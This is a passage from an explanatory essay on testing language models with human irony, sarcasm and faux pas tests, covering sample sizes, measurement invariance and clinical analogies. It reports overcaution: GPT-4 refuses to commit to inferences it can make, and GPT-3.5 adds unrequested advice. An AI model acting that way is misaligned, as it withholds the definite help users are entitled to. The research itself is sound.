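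The models' scores fell to about chance when Scott and colleagues added up to 15 seconds of the preceding programme, though this context should have made sarcasm easier to recognise. The researchers suspect that the models failed to identify which statement they had to judge, even though the instructions quoted it. Clinical stories avoid this difficulty because they are short and the test question is about one obvious remark.

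Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Spoken Sarcasm Detection* that sound can also mislead a model. They tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a small model that accepts text, sound and video. Adding sound to the transcript raised its F1 score on English sitcoms from 54 to 62 but lowered it on Chinese stand-up comedy from 58 to 55. In the Chinese clips, sound helped the model find 34 sarcastic remarks it had missed, but also led it to label 43 sincere remarks as sarcastic. Li and colleagues link this to earlier evidence that such models respond to a stereotype of expressive speech, with raised pitch and irregular pauses, which differs from how sarcastic people sound.

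Some evidence suggests that models can interpret social scenes on film. *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* reports that GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, rated the social content of film scenes much as people did. Its ratings agreed with theirs more closely on what viewers can see than on what they have to infer, and sarcasm usually has to be inferred.

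All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may be better at using voices and faces. But published scores from written tests can't show whether they are.

### Schoolchildren and paid adults

The two human groups compared with GPT-4 had little in common. Yakura used scores from Japanese schoolchildren aged eight to ten. Strachan and colleagues recruited native English speakers aged 18 to 70 through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them £12 an hour. They excluded anyone with a history of psychiatric conditions or dyslexia, and collected no other information about the participants.

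"Human level" therefore means an average of 3.3 out of 5 on the MSST for the children, and close to full marks on the twelve irony stories for the adults. Nobody knows how either group would have done on the other's test. Because the tests were different, GPT-4's scores, which were below the children's and above the adults', don't show that it understands irony worse than a child and better than an adult.

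Excluding people with a psychiatric history makes sense when a clinician wants to know whether a patient differs from people without a disorder. It makes less sense for a claim that a model outperforms humans in general, because it leaves out many people, including some who find these tests hard. The exclusion probably raised the human average a little.

Using paid online participants may have lowered the human score. Across all their experiments, Strachan and colleagues removed 13 people who seemed to have used a language model or whose responses did not answer the questions. Others may have rushed undetected. When a test is easy, lapses of attention can cause a large share of the mistakes, so a model might score higher than people partly because the people got bored.

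Adding a clinical group to the comparison does not necessarily help to interpret a model's score. *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?* compares ChatGPT-4 with typically developing and autistic people. On a test of advanced theory of mind, its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the typically developing group (p = 0.39) and was higher than that of the autistic group (p = 0.02). On a test of attributing emotions, its total score did not differ significantly from either group's (p = 0.57 and p = 0.50), so that test gives no basis for calling the model typical or atypical.

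### Fifteen chats with one model

Strachan and colleagues' statistical tests treat each chat as an independent observation, like a person. But people's scores vary because people differ in vocabulary, experience and attention, whereas one model's scores vary because it chooses its words partly at random. If that randomness were switched off, the model would give almost the same answers every time. A researcher could then collect 1,500 nearly identical chats and report a tiny p-value, but would learn no more than from the first chat.

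Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that researchers have not agreed on whether to treat a model as an individual, a population or something else. Some create a population by telling the model to play many characters, but the results may then depend on which characters they choose. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) discusses the tendency of simulated test-takers to vary less than real people. Nearly all the simulated test-takers answer easy questions correctly, so their answers reveal little about how difficult each question is. Clinical stories are meant to be easy for people without an impairment, so they are likely to have this problem too.

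### How a difference of zero can be significant

Strachan and colleagues report Z = 0.00 and p = 0.040 for GPT-4's advantage on irony. The zero is probably a difference in scores, because a true Z of zero would mean no evidence of any difference. They also report an effect size of 0.32, which they calculated by dividing Z by the square root of the total sample size. With 50 people and 15 chats, that implies a Z of about 2.6. Their supplement labels the corresponding values in similar comparisons "Estimate", which for this kind of test is normally the median of the differences between every chat's score and every person's score.

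Such a difference can be zero and still significant, as an invented example shows. Suppose all 15 chats and 33 of the 50 people score 12 out of 12. Of the other people, 12 miss one story and five miss two. If we pair each chat with each person, about two thirds of the pairs are ties, so the median difference is zero.

The significance test ranks all 65 scores and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. All 17 imperfect scores belong to people, which would be unlikely if the scores of chats and people came from the same distribution. Z is about 2.6 and p is about 0.01, or about 0.04 after the kind of correction for multiple comparisons that Strachan and colleagues used.

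In this example, people average 11.6 out of 12 stories correct and the model averages 12, a gap of less than half a story. Because nobody can score more than 12, the test can't show how well the model or the best people might do on harder irony.

### What one run of five questions can exclude

The MSST has the opposite problem. GPT-4 scored one out of five on sarcasm, far below the children's average, but five questions are too few to rule out chance. The table shows how often different respondents would get at most one right, assuming the questions are equally hard and the answers are independent.

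| Respondent | Chance of answering each question correctly | Chance of scoring 0 or 1 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure guesser with five options | 20% | 74% |
| Respondent at the Asperger group's average (1.8 out of 5) | 36% | 41% |
| Respondent at the schoolchildren's average (3.3 out of 5) | 66% | 5% |
| Respondent who nearly always understands sarcasm | 90% | 0.05% |

A guesser with a 0.2 chance of answering each of five questions correctly has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of getting them all wrong and about a 41 percent chance (5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴) of getting exactly one right. The chance of getting at most one right is therefore about 74 percent. With a 0.66 chance of answering each question correctly, it falls to about 5 percent.

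One run is therefore enough to show that GPT-4 almost certainly couldn't answer questions like these reliably. It is also fairly good evidence that GPT-4 did worse than the average schoolchild. But it can't distinguish guessing from a weak ability to recognise sarcasm. It also doesn't establish that GPT-4 was worse than the children with Asperger syndrome, because someone whose ability matched their average would do as badly in about two runs out of five.

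The 5 percent figure also assumes that every child has the same 66 percent chance of answering each question correctly, but children differ. If half of them had a 90 percent chance on each question and the other half had a 42 percent chance, the average would still be 66 percent, but about 15 percent of the children would score 0 or 1. GPT-4's score might therefore not be very unusual for an ordinary schoolchild. However, differences in difficulty between the questions would make such low scores somewhat rarer.

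The evidence is stronger for Yakura's six models as a group. Together they answered five of 30 sarcasm questions correctly, and guessing would produce six on average. Several of the models are closely related, so this is weaker evidence than six independent results, but it would still be very surprising if models like these were as accurate as the children.

### Does the test measure the same thing in both?

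Even with large samples and identical procedures, equal scores need not mean equal ability. Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance: a test must measure the same thing in the same way in both groups. Sühr and colleagues give the formal definition, which William Meredith published in 1993:

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the ability, g for the group and F for the probability distribution of the answers. The equation means that, among respondents with the same ability, their group makes no difference to the answers they are likely to give.

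Researchers often assume that the score on each question equals a baseline, plus the ability multiplied by a weight, plus random error. They estimate the baselines and weights separately for each group. If the weights differ, the question measures the ability better in one group than in the other. If the baselines differ, the question is easier for one group for reasons unrelated to the ability.

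The garden question shows how this could happen. A child and a model could be equally good at working out what speakers believe, but the model might choose "lovely" more often because the word is close in meaning to "beautiful" in the story. It would then score lower than the child. On a story that closely resembles thousands in its training data, it might score higher. Either effect could produce a difference in scores, and the two could also cancel out and make unequal abilities look equal.

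Nobody appears to have tested measurement invariance between people and models on an irony test. Doing so would be difficult because the usual methods require a large sample from each group. Sühr and colleagues mention a public ranking of about 4,500 models, but many of these are modified versions of a few originals, so it is unclear what a representative sample of models would be.

Strachan and colleagues compared scores item by item and found no systematic tendency for people and models to fail the same items. If a test worked in the same way for both, we would expect the items that are hard for people to be hard for models too. The finding is therefore indirect evidence that the tests work differently for people and models, but it is weak evidence, because people and GPT-4 made too few mistakes on most of the tests to allow much comparison.

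The same approach is common in research on school exams. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) calls a model psychometrically plausible if its answers fit each question's characteristics for human test-takers, such as difficulty. According to *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, models often preserve much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varies widely between subjects and tests.

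Respondents can also reach the same right answers in different ways, which their scores don't show. *GPT-4o reads the mind in the eyes* (2024) describes an experiment in which respondents judged people's mental states from photographs of their eyes. Judging by the pattern of errors, GPT-4o processed the information in a different way when the photographs were turned upside down, whereas people's processing changed only in degree.

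### Evidence from questionnaires

The clearest failures of measurement invariance come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises a study of three models that tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites. Their answers also did not group into the five personality traits the questionnaire measures in people, even where Cronbach's alpha looked acceptable. Consistent answers therefore did not guarantee that the test was measuring the intended traits.

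The language of a test can also affect a model's scores. *AIPsychoBench* (2025) compares models' scores on psychological scales in eight languages. In 43 of 112 subcategories, scores in other languages differed from the English ones by 5 to 20 percent. This is a reason for caution when comparing a model's answers in English with norms from Japanese children.

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Jung, Lutz and colleagues gave 17 models questionnaires about sexism, racism and morality. Small changes in wording had little effect on the answers, but reversing the order of the options made them much less consistent. The researchers then gave the models practical tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The questionnaire scores did not predict how the models behaved in these tasks. If anything,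 models that appeared less sexist or racist on the questionnaires tended to show more bias.

These findings apply only partly to irony. Irony questions have correct answers, unlike attitude questionnaires, for which a model may have learned which opinions sound acceptable. A model that agreed with everything would get only about half of Strachan and colleagues' irony items right. But option order could easily affect answers on the MSST, where each question has five options and Yakura reports a single answer from each model.

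Some of the problems are older than language models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Theory of Mind Benchmarks for LLMs*, cite a review of 220 theory-of-mind measures for children. Only about a fifth of the measures came with any information on reliability or validity. Strachan and colleagues were more confident in their reply to reviewers, describing all their published tests except the irony test as highly reliable in people.

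### Cut-offs and mental ages

A clinical cut-off is a score below which a clinician suspects an impairment. It is useful because researchers have compared people with and without a diagnosis and found that low scores are more common among those with one. A person's score is therefore some evidence of the difficulties they are likely to have outside the test. Nobody has identified a group of impaired models or studied how they behave outside the test, so a score below the cut-off shows only that a model gave as many wrong answers as some patients do.

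Some clinical scores depend even more heavily on human norms. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* describes an Italian test battery in which respondents rate how serious various breaches of social rules are. No total is objectively correct. A very high or low total may be informative about a patient because it is unusual among people, but that does not establish what the same total would mean for a model.

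Assigning a model a mental age has similar problems. Yakura concludes that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 understand metaphors as well as children aged eight to ten, and finds this consistent with Michal Kosinski's comparison of GPT-4 with an eight-year-old on theory-of-mind tasks. But many adults might also score four out of five on the metaphor questions, so that score can't establish a mental age.

GPT-4's mental age would also depend on the test. It did about as well as the children on metaphors and much worse on sarcasm, but it scored higher than nine- and ten-year-olds on van Duijn and colleagues' questions about nested beliefs. A mental age is useful for a child because children's abilities tend to develop together, so a teacher who knows it can guess what else the child will understand. We can't make such guesses about a model that does well on one test and badly on another when people of the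 same age find the two tests about equally easy.

### The case for a matched comparison

Comparing behaviour does not require measurement invariance. If people and models read the same text, answer the same questions and are marked the same way, the results show which answered more accurately. This is the best defence of Strachan and colleagues' method. Even Sühr and colleagues, who want researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests, accept that such comparisons can provide valuable insight into what models can do. They object to treating the scores as measurements of a human trait, and point out that a heart-rate monitor attached to a robot arm might display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

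New human data can also correct mistaken assumptions about people. Tomer Ullman altered false-belief stories in ways that should not matter to anyone with a theory of mind, for example by making the containers transparent so that the character could see where the object was. GPT-3.5 failed many of them. Strachan and colleagues gave similar stories to 757 people and found that people also often failed when the containers were transparent, or when the object lay on top of a container instead of inside it. People did much better when another character had told the absent character about the move. Both GPT models got this version wrong, and it was the only one that clearly separated them from people.

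In the review file, a reviewer admits to sharing ChatGPT's doubts about a faux pas story in which a guest insults an apple pie. The researchers checked the human results and found that people gave the expected answer only 78 percent of the time, so they replaced the story in the article with the one about Jill's curtains, where the figure was 92 percent.

A text-only comparison can be fair in this way and still cover only part of irony. In Scott and colleagues' study, people did almost as well with scripted satire from transcripts as from sound. However, they would be unable to detect TASIT's simple sarcasm from a transcript alone. A model that equals people on written stories may therefore be far behind them in spoken conversation.

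A matched comparison on the MSST would be easy to run. Researchers could give the English questions to current models many times, varying the order of the options, and give the same questions to a new group of English-speaking children and adults. They could then compare the models with people who had read the same words, instead of with Japanese schoolchildren who had chosen from differently worded options.

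## What does a wrong answer show?

GPT-4 scored at least as well as people on irony, hints and the Strange Stories, but clearly worse on the faux pas test. LLaMA2-70B, the weakest of the three models on the other tests, scored better than people on the faux pas test. In two further experiments, Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 could work out what the speaker knew, and that LLaMA2-70B's high score came at least partly from a tendency to answer "didn't know" regardless of the story.

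### A failure to commit

To score a point, a respondent had to answer that the speaker didn't know the awkward fact, for example that Lisa didn't know Jill's curtains were new. On the ten published stories, GPT-4 typically got about four fewer right than people did, and GPT-3.5 about eight fewer. LLaMA2-70B got about one more right than people did.

The two GPT models recognised that the listener would be hurt, and sometimes explained why. Only two of 349 responses claimed that the speaker knew the awkward fact. In nearly all their errors, the models declined to decide whether the speaker knew. GPT-4, for example, said it was "unclear from the story" whether Lisa knew about the curtains.

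That is literally true, because the story never states what Lisa knew. But Lisa says she hopes Jill will get some new curtains. This would be a strange thing to say if she knew the curtains were new, unless she wanted to be cruel. Most people conclude that she didn't know.

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations for GPT-4's answers:

- **Failure of inference.** GPT-4 could not work out what the speaker knew.
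- **Buridan's ass.** GPT-4 could think of the right explanation but couldn't choose between it and others. The name comes from the donkey that starves between two equally attractive bales of hay.
- **Hyperconservatism.** GPT-4 could tell which explanation was most likely but would not commit to it without full evidence.

The original answers could not settle the question. Strachan and colleagues tried giving credit whenever a model mentioned that the speaker might not have known, but scores hardly rose because the models had usually replied only that the information wasn't in the story.

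The researchers therefore asked whether it was more likely that Richard remembered James giving him a toy aeroplane or that he did not, instead of simply asking whether he remembered. GPT-4 now answered correctly every time, in 15 chats of 15 stories each. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, failing on about 9 percent of items. Strachan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's earlier errors came from excessive caution in committing to an answer.

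The result is strong evidence against the first explanation, at least for GPT-4. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4 had made the inference when it answered the original question but withheld it. Under the new wording, the model has to compare two possibilities, which might prompt an inference it would not otherwise make. Strachan and colleagues seem to accept this, since they suggest that GPT models can make such inferences but, unlike people, don't make them spontaneously to reduce uncertainty.

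The explanations for correct answers were also often poor. The most common kind was circular, as in the response that Lisa probably did not know the curtains were new because she made the comment "without realizing that Jill had just purchased them". Few responses included reasoning about what Lisa would have said if she had known. People did not take this version of the test, so it is unclear whether their explanations would have been better.

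Strachan and colleagues suspect that the caution comes from training meant to stop models from making things up. This could explain why GPT-4 did well on hints, where it could speculate freely, but badly on a question that required a definite conclusion. They did not test the idea, which would require comparing the model before and after that training. Caution also can't explain every failure, since GPT-4 chose "lovely" on the MSST's garden question when it could have chosen "don't know".

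A wrong answer can come from an ambiguous question. In one of the original faux pas stories, Alice tells Emma she is sorry about Emma's story, then notices that Emma hasn't heard the results of the competition. The question is whether Alice realised that Emma hadn't heard. The expected answer is no, because Alice didn't realise it when she spoke, but she apparently did a moment later. Both people and models sometimes answered yes for this reason, and the researchers accepted the answer.

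### Three versions of one story

The rewording left another problem. Every story still contained a faux pas, so a model could get full marks by always answering "didn't know".

Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each with three endings. In one story, Michael, who was an awkward boy and wrote poetry at school, meets his former classmate Amanda at a reunion. In the faux pas version, Amanda tells him about an awkward boy who wrote poetry and says she hopes he won't be there. In the neutral version, she asks, "Do you know where the bar is?" In the knowledge-implied version, she asks, "Do you still write poetry?" After each version, the respondent judges whether it is more likely that Amanda realised Michael was that boy or that she did not.

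Each of the 900 human participants read only one version of one story, while each model answered every version 15 times in separate chats. A respondent who uses the story should answer "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, and "knew" more often when the remark implies knowledge.

People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 all showed both differences, but GPT-4 was less likely than people to give a definite answer. It gave none in 42 of 90 neutral cases, compared with 28 of 303 for people. That is reasonable when a story contains no clue, but GPT-4 also gave no definite answer in 17 of 90 cases where the remark implied knowledge, while all 298 people gave one.

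LLaMA2-70B showed only the first difference. It answered "didn't know" more often for the faux pas than for the neutral version, so its answers depended at least partly on the story. But it did not reliably distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge (p = 0.18). The Bayes factor of 0.56 is too close to 1 to establish that there was no difference.

The clearest evidence of bias comes from another question, which asked whether anyone in the story had said something they should not have. The table shows how often each group answered yes.

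| Respondent | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

LLaMA2-70B answered that every story contained something offensive, including one in which Amanda only asked for directions to the bar. Its nearly perfect score on the original test is therefore not evidence that it understood faux pas better than people. GPT-4, which had failed the original test, gave answers much closer to people's.

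The original scores ranked the models in the wrong order because GPT-4 lost points for an inference it could make, while LLaMA2-70B gained points for an answer it tended to give whether or not it was correct.

### Other faux pas experiments

*How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023) had already found a similar bias in other models. It used the ten published faux pas stories and ten control stories in which nobody says anything awkward. The researchers told the models to answer yes or no where possible, and to choose the most probable answer if in doubt. The table shows results for four of the 14 models.

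| Model | Noticed the faux pas (out of 10) | Recognised that there was none (out of 10) | All four questions right on a faux pas story (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 10 | 3 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| T5-11b | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Flan-T5-large scored highest in the first column and T5-11b second highest, but both also answered that something was wrong in every harmless story (second column). No model came close to the average of 8.2 complete stories for children aged nine to eleven.

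ChatGPT made the opposite error, missing four of the ten faux pas. It answered the question about what the speaker knew correctly seven times out of ten, far better than GPT-3.5 did on Strachan and colleagues' open version. Having to give a definite answer probably helped, though the two teams may have used different versions of the model. Caution may not explain all its errors, since it still got three wrong.

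Shapira and colleagues also let ChatGPT answer the first question freely. Of its 20 answers, 18 contained the correct response somewhere, but the researchers rated all 20 as both persuasive and equivocal. They warn of the ELIZA effect, named after a 1960s chatbot, in which people credit a program with understanding because its replies sound intelligent. Depending on how strict the examiner is, such answers could get nearly full marks or mostly fail.

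The second question caused further errors because it asks what the characters should not have said, even when nobody said anything wrong. Every model except ChatGPT failed this question on all ten control stories, either choosing a harmless remark or inventing one. Strachan and colleagues asked the same question after all three versions of their stories. LLaMA2-70B may have found offence everywhere partly because the question implied that there was some.

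Shapira and colleagues then asked models to write their own faux pas stories. ChatGPT produced eight, but each stated outright that the speaker lacked some information, which a good faux pas story leaves the reader to infer. GPT-3 failed to produce any. In one attempt, a girl is embarrassed because she forgot that her parents were rich.

Results on a larger set of 44 stories depend heavily on the scoring rule. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, found that GPT-4 answered 74 percent of the questions correctly but got all four questions right on only 27 percent of the stories. A respondent who always gave the most common answer, without reading the stories, would have scored 55 percent on questions and 30 percent on stories, so GPT-4 did no better than that respondent on the stricter measure.

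But this low figure need not indicate a further problem. If a respondent has a 74 percent chance of answering each question correctly and the errors are independent, the chance of getting all four right is 0.74⁴, or about 30 percent, which is almost exactly GPT-4's score.

Models did relatively well on the faux pas questions in *ToMBench* (2024), a large multiple-choice test, so it is too broad to conclude that language models fail faux pas tests, even for the models of 2023 and 2024. Their results depended on the model, the questions and the scoring.

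### Does ChatGPT answer like an autistic person?

Some researchers compare models' mistakes with those of people who have a particular diagnosis. In *Does ChatGPT have a typical or atypical theory of mind?*, Attanasio and colleagues gave ChatGPT two Italian tests. One was their 13-item adaptation of the Strange Stories. In the other, ChatGPT had to identify the emotion a character would feel in each of 58 situations. They compared the results with those of 51 autistic people and two groups of 54 typically developing people. The average age in each group was in the early twenties.

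| Respondent | Strange Stories (out of 13) | Emotions (out of 58) |
|---|---|---|
| Typically developing people | 11.5 | 40.2 |
| Autistic people | 9.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11 | 31 |
| GPT-4 | 13 | 38 |

Attanasio and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's accuracy is halfway between that of the two human groups, but this describes only two of the four scores. GPT-4 did better than both groups on the Strange Stories, and GPT-3.5 did worse than both on emotions. Each model took each test only once.

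Their second comparison concerns style. ChatGPT's answers were long and repetitive and often digressed, and the researchers found the same tendencies in some answers from autistic participants. In one story, Ms Rossi tells a boy that she will have to drown her kittens if nobody takes them. The correct answer is that the threat isn't true and she is trying to persuade him. GPT-3.5 identified the attempt at persuasion but answered that it could not determine whether the threat was true, then recommended animal shelters and neutering. One autistic participant similarly replied that it was difficult to reach a correct answer from the available evidence.

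The two similar answers may have quite different causes. GPT-3.5's answer resembles the GPT models' answers about Lisa and the curtains, so the same tendency not to commit could explain it. The digression about animal welfare may come from training that rewards thorough and responsible advice. Neither explanation would apply to the autistic participant. The comparison also hides how much autistic people differ from one another, since 53 percent of them passed the kitten story. Attanasio and colleagues acknowledge that they judged style only qualitatively and that future studies should examine it more systematically.

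Yakura extends the analogy from behaviour to the brain. Some researchers link understanding sarcasm to the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional learning. People with the former diagnosis of Asperger syndrome reportedly have weaker connections there, and Adachi and colleagues suggested this might contribute to their difficulty with sarcasm. Yakura sees a similar gap between metaphor and sarcasm in GPT-4's scores and concludes that models may need a different kind of training to develop emotional intelligence. This could include examples like those used in social skills training, and images of facial expressions.

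Such training might well help, but research on the amygdala is little reason to expect it to. Even in people, the link between the amygdala and sarcasm comprehension in Asperger syndrome is a hypothesis. GPT-4 has no amygdala, so a low sarcasm score can't indicate a fault in one. The proposal can be tested without reference to the brain, by training a model on the new material and checking whether it understands sarcasm better.

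### What clinicians infer from a selective deficit

Clinicians and neuropsychologists infer from a patient's mistakes which parts of the mind are impaired, often with good reason. If a patient can do one task but not another, some process that only the second task needs may be impaired. A single case is weak evidence, because the second task might be harder. The evidence is better if another patient has the opposite pattern, which researchers call a double dissociation. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* gives a well-known example. Damage to Broca's area impairs speech production, and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension, which suggests that the two functions are at least partly independent.

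This reasoning depends on three assumptions. First, people's minds must be organised in broadly the same way, so that a discovery about one patient applies to others. Second, the mind must have parts that can fail separately. Third, damage must leave the rest of the system more or less as it was. If the brain reorganised itself completely after a stroke, we could learn little from a patient's mistakes about how a healthy brain works.

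Researchers disagree about how far these assumptions hold even for people. The assumptions are particularly doubtful for conditions such as autism, which affect development from early on. A child who has difficulty with one process may learn to do many other things differently, so there may never have been a typical system with one part missing. *Contributions from specific and general factors to unique deficits* notes that researchers have applied the logic of double dissociation to developmental conditions, and that critics of this approach include Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith. *Developmental cognitive genetics* adds that difficulties in such conditions can occur separately but often occur together, which researchers who look only for dissociations tend to ignore.

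We have no good reason to make the first assumption about a language model. People have similar brains because they share an evolutionary history and develop in similar ways. GPT-4 shares neither, so we can't assume that it divides the work of understanding a story as a person does. A model may have parts that do different jobs, but we can't tell from a test score whether any of them corresponds to a part of the human mind. The third assumption doesn't apply, because GPT-4 did not start out with a typical adult's abilities and then lose one.

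Strachan and colleagues' results show how misleading the clinical inference could be. GPT-4 did better than people on irony and worse on faux pas, while LLaMA2-70B did the reverse. In two patients, this would look like a double dissociation, and a neuropsychologist might suspect that irony and faux pas depend on separate abilities. The follow-up experiments suggest that the faux pas scores differed because GPT-4 tended not to commit to an answer and LLaMA2-70B answered "didn't know" too readily.

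### A dementia test for chatbots

*Age against the machine* (Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz, 2024), a study in the medical journal *BMJ*, gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. A score of 26 or more out of 30 is generally considered normal. GPT-4o scored 26, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25, Gemini 1.5 22 and Gemini 1.0 16. Partly as a joke, the study applied a clinical label to these results, reporting signs of mild cognitive impairment in every model except GPT-4o.

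The diagnosis of GPT-4 and Claude depended on a question that makes little sense for a chatbot. Both lost two points for failing to name the place and city they were in, and would otherwise have scored 27 and passed. Claude replied that this would depend on where the user was, and the researchers noted that patients with dementia often turn the question back on the doctor in this way. A patient who doesn't know which city the clinic is in may be seriously disoriented, but a chatbot isn't in the clinic.

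Dayan and colleagues also wrote that older chatbots, like older patients, tended to do worse, and that the six-point gap between the two versions of Gemini might indicate "rapidly progressing dementia". But the newer version scored higher, so the gap reflects an improvement from one product to the next rather than a decline in any model. According to Live Science's *Older AI models show signs of cognitive decline, study shows*, Aaron Sterling and Roxana Daneshjou similarly argued that researchers would have to test the same model more than once to find a decline.

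Dayan replied that many critics had taken the framing too literally. The article appeared in the journal's humorous Christmas issue, and it states that its clinical terms are only metaphors. Its serious purpose was to show how models differ from people, and some of the errors did show this. All five models failed to draw a clock showing ten past eleven, though some could produce a realistic clock with the hands in the wrong place. These errors are useful evidence of what those models could not do in 2024, even without a diagnosis.

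### Mistakes as clues

A pattern of mistakes can still suggest where to look for a cause. Strachan and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 kept answering that the story didn't give enough information, which led them to suspect excessive caution. They didn't have to assume that GPT-4 works like a human brain, because they tested the idea on GPT-4 itself. The comparisons by Yakura and by Attanasio and colleagues can be useful in the same way. For example, Attanasio and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 had trouble with anger and sadness because its training favours positive language. Researchers could test this with stories that differ only in whether the character has reason to be pleased or angry.

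Clinical experience can also help researchers choose the right checks. Strachan and colleagues' first experiment left out the kind of control stories that the adult faux pas test includes. Those stories would probably have shown from the start that LLaMA2-70B reported offence whether or not a story contained any.

Rephrasing the question is another easy check. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, which gave models tests for damage to the front of the brain, acknowledges that better instructions might have prevented some of the errors. If rephrasing removes a model's mistake, the model probably did not lack the ability. If the mistake persists across different wordings, answer formats and new stories, an inability becomes more likely, though the mistake still doesn't show which part of the model is responsible.

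## Do models recognise irony by working out what the speaker thinks?

A model could do well on most irony tests simply by treating any positive remark about a bad outcome as ironic. This rule compares words with facts and ignores what the speaker believes or wants. GPT-4's high score on Strachan and colleagues' irony items is as consistent with this rule as with mentalizing.

Lies can help show whether models recognise irony by working out what the speaker thinks or by detecting a mismatch between words and facts, because a lie about a bad outcome contains the same mismatch as an ironic remark. Ten models tested this way recognised that the speaker wanted to deceive, but still rated the lie as highly ironic. This is good evidence that their irony ratings depended mainly on the mismatch, but much weaker evidence that they could not work out what the speaker had in mind.

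### The mismatch rule

Programmers used such rules on purpose before language models became common. *Irony Detection, Reasoning and Understanding in Zero-shot Learning* (Yi, Xia and Long, 2025) describes an early detector that searched tweets for positive sentiment followed by an undesirable state. It would catch "I love it when my train is late", for example. The method works for some kinds of irony, even though nobody would credit the program with a theory of mind.

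A language model may have learned a more flexible version of the rule from sarcastic scenes in its training data. This version would be much like the reality-based shortcut that Gyori suspected some autistic people use.

There is even a formal theory of irony that leaves out the speaker's motives. Spinoso-Di Piano, Austin and colleagues (2025), in *(RSA)^2*, describe a listener who considers whether a remark is literal or ironic, works out what it would mean in each case, and weights the two meanings by how likely each case is:

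P(m | c, u) = Σ P(m | c, u, r) × P(r | c, u)

Here m is the meaning, c the context, u the remark and r the speaker's strategy (literal or ironic), and the sum runs over the strategies. If somebody says "the weather is amazing" in a blizzard and the listener is 90 percent sure the remark is ironic, most of the probability goes to the meaning "terrible".

For remarks about the weather, the theory's predictions differed from people's interpretations by an average of 0.123 on a probability scale from 0 to 1. An older theory that also includes the speaker's emotions did about as well (0.128). So a listener may not need to know why somebody is being ironic. But the researchers took the probability of irony from people's judgments, and people may have needed to think about the speaker to make those judgments.

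### Errors, context and scrambled stories

Hu, Floyd and colleagues' *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (2022) was an early attempt to explain models' scores. It compared seven models with 374 people on multiple-choice questions about irony, metaphor, white lies and other kinds of pragmatic language. In one irony item, two children are fighting in the back of a car and their father says, "Oh, it is so pleasant here." The options are that he does not want to listen to them arguing, that he enjoys it, that the air conditioning is cooling the car, and that he has remembered his wife's birthday.

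The second option takes the father literally, and the last two are distractors for anyone who has not followed the story. People mostly chose the right answer, sometimes the literal one and rarely a distractor. The best model, text-davinci-002 from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, showed a similar pattern but chose the literal answer more often than people did. The models did worst on humour, irony and remarks that break the normal rules of conversation.

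When Hu and colleagues removed the stories and left only the remark and the question, accuracy fell more for irony than for any other task, in both people and models. The mismatch rule predicts this, because no one can detect a mismatch without knowing the facts. But reasoning about the speaker also requires the facts, so the result does not favour either explanation.

The researchers also shuffled the sentences or words of each item, and the best models still did reasonably well on most tasks, with metaphor the main exception. Shuffling a story makes it hard to tell who knows what, but leaves in words like "fighting" and "pleasant", which may be enough to reveal a clash. The result fits the mismatch rule somewhat better than mentalizing, but nobody gave the shuffled stories to people, who might also have done better than expected.

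Hu and colleagues left open whether the models had no theory of mind or had picked up a rough version of one while learning to predict text. They noted that their items were not designed to require theory of mind. The models they tested are now several generations old, but the same problem affects newer studies that compare people's and models' answers without varying what the speaker knows.

In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues (2026) collected ratings from 211 students and several models on 240 short sentences. Some were sarcastic, such as "Nice perfume. How long did you marinate in it?" There were 40 questions about each sentence, such as whether it was sarcastic, positive or concerning.

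The researchers first checked whether a model's average ratings for each type of sentence rose and fell with people's. They then compared the ratings for every pair of sentences, to see whether the pairs that people rated similarly were also rated similarly by the model. In the second experiment, GPT-4's overall correlation with people was 0.76 on the first measure and 0.64 on the second. Two halves of the human group agreed with each other more closely than the models agreed with people.

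Bollepally and colleagues conclude that similar answers can come from different underlying representations. They may be right, but both measures use ratings, so neither shows what happens inside a model. The lower figure shows that GPT-4 grouped the sentences somewhat differently from people. The sentences also had no context, so there was no bad outcome for the words to contradict and no listener whose knowledge could matter.

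### Why a lie is a better test

An ironic speaker and a liar can say the same false sentence about the same facts, as in Sullivan and colleagues' story about Frank and the dirty dishes. The mismatch rule gives the same answer in both cases, so telling them apart requires considering the speaker's intention or some clue to it.

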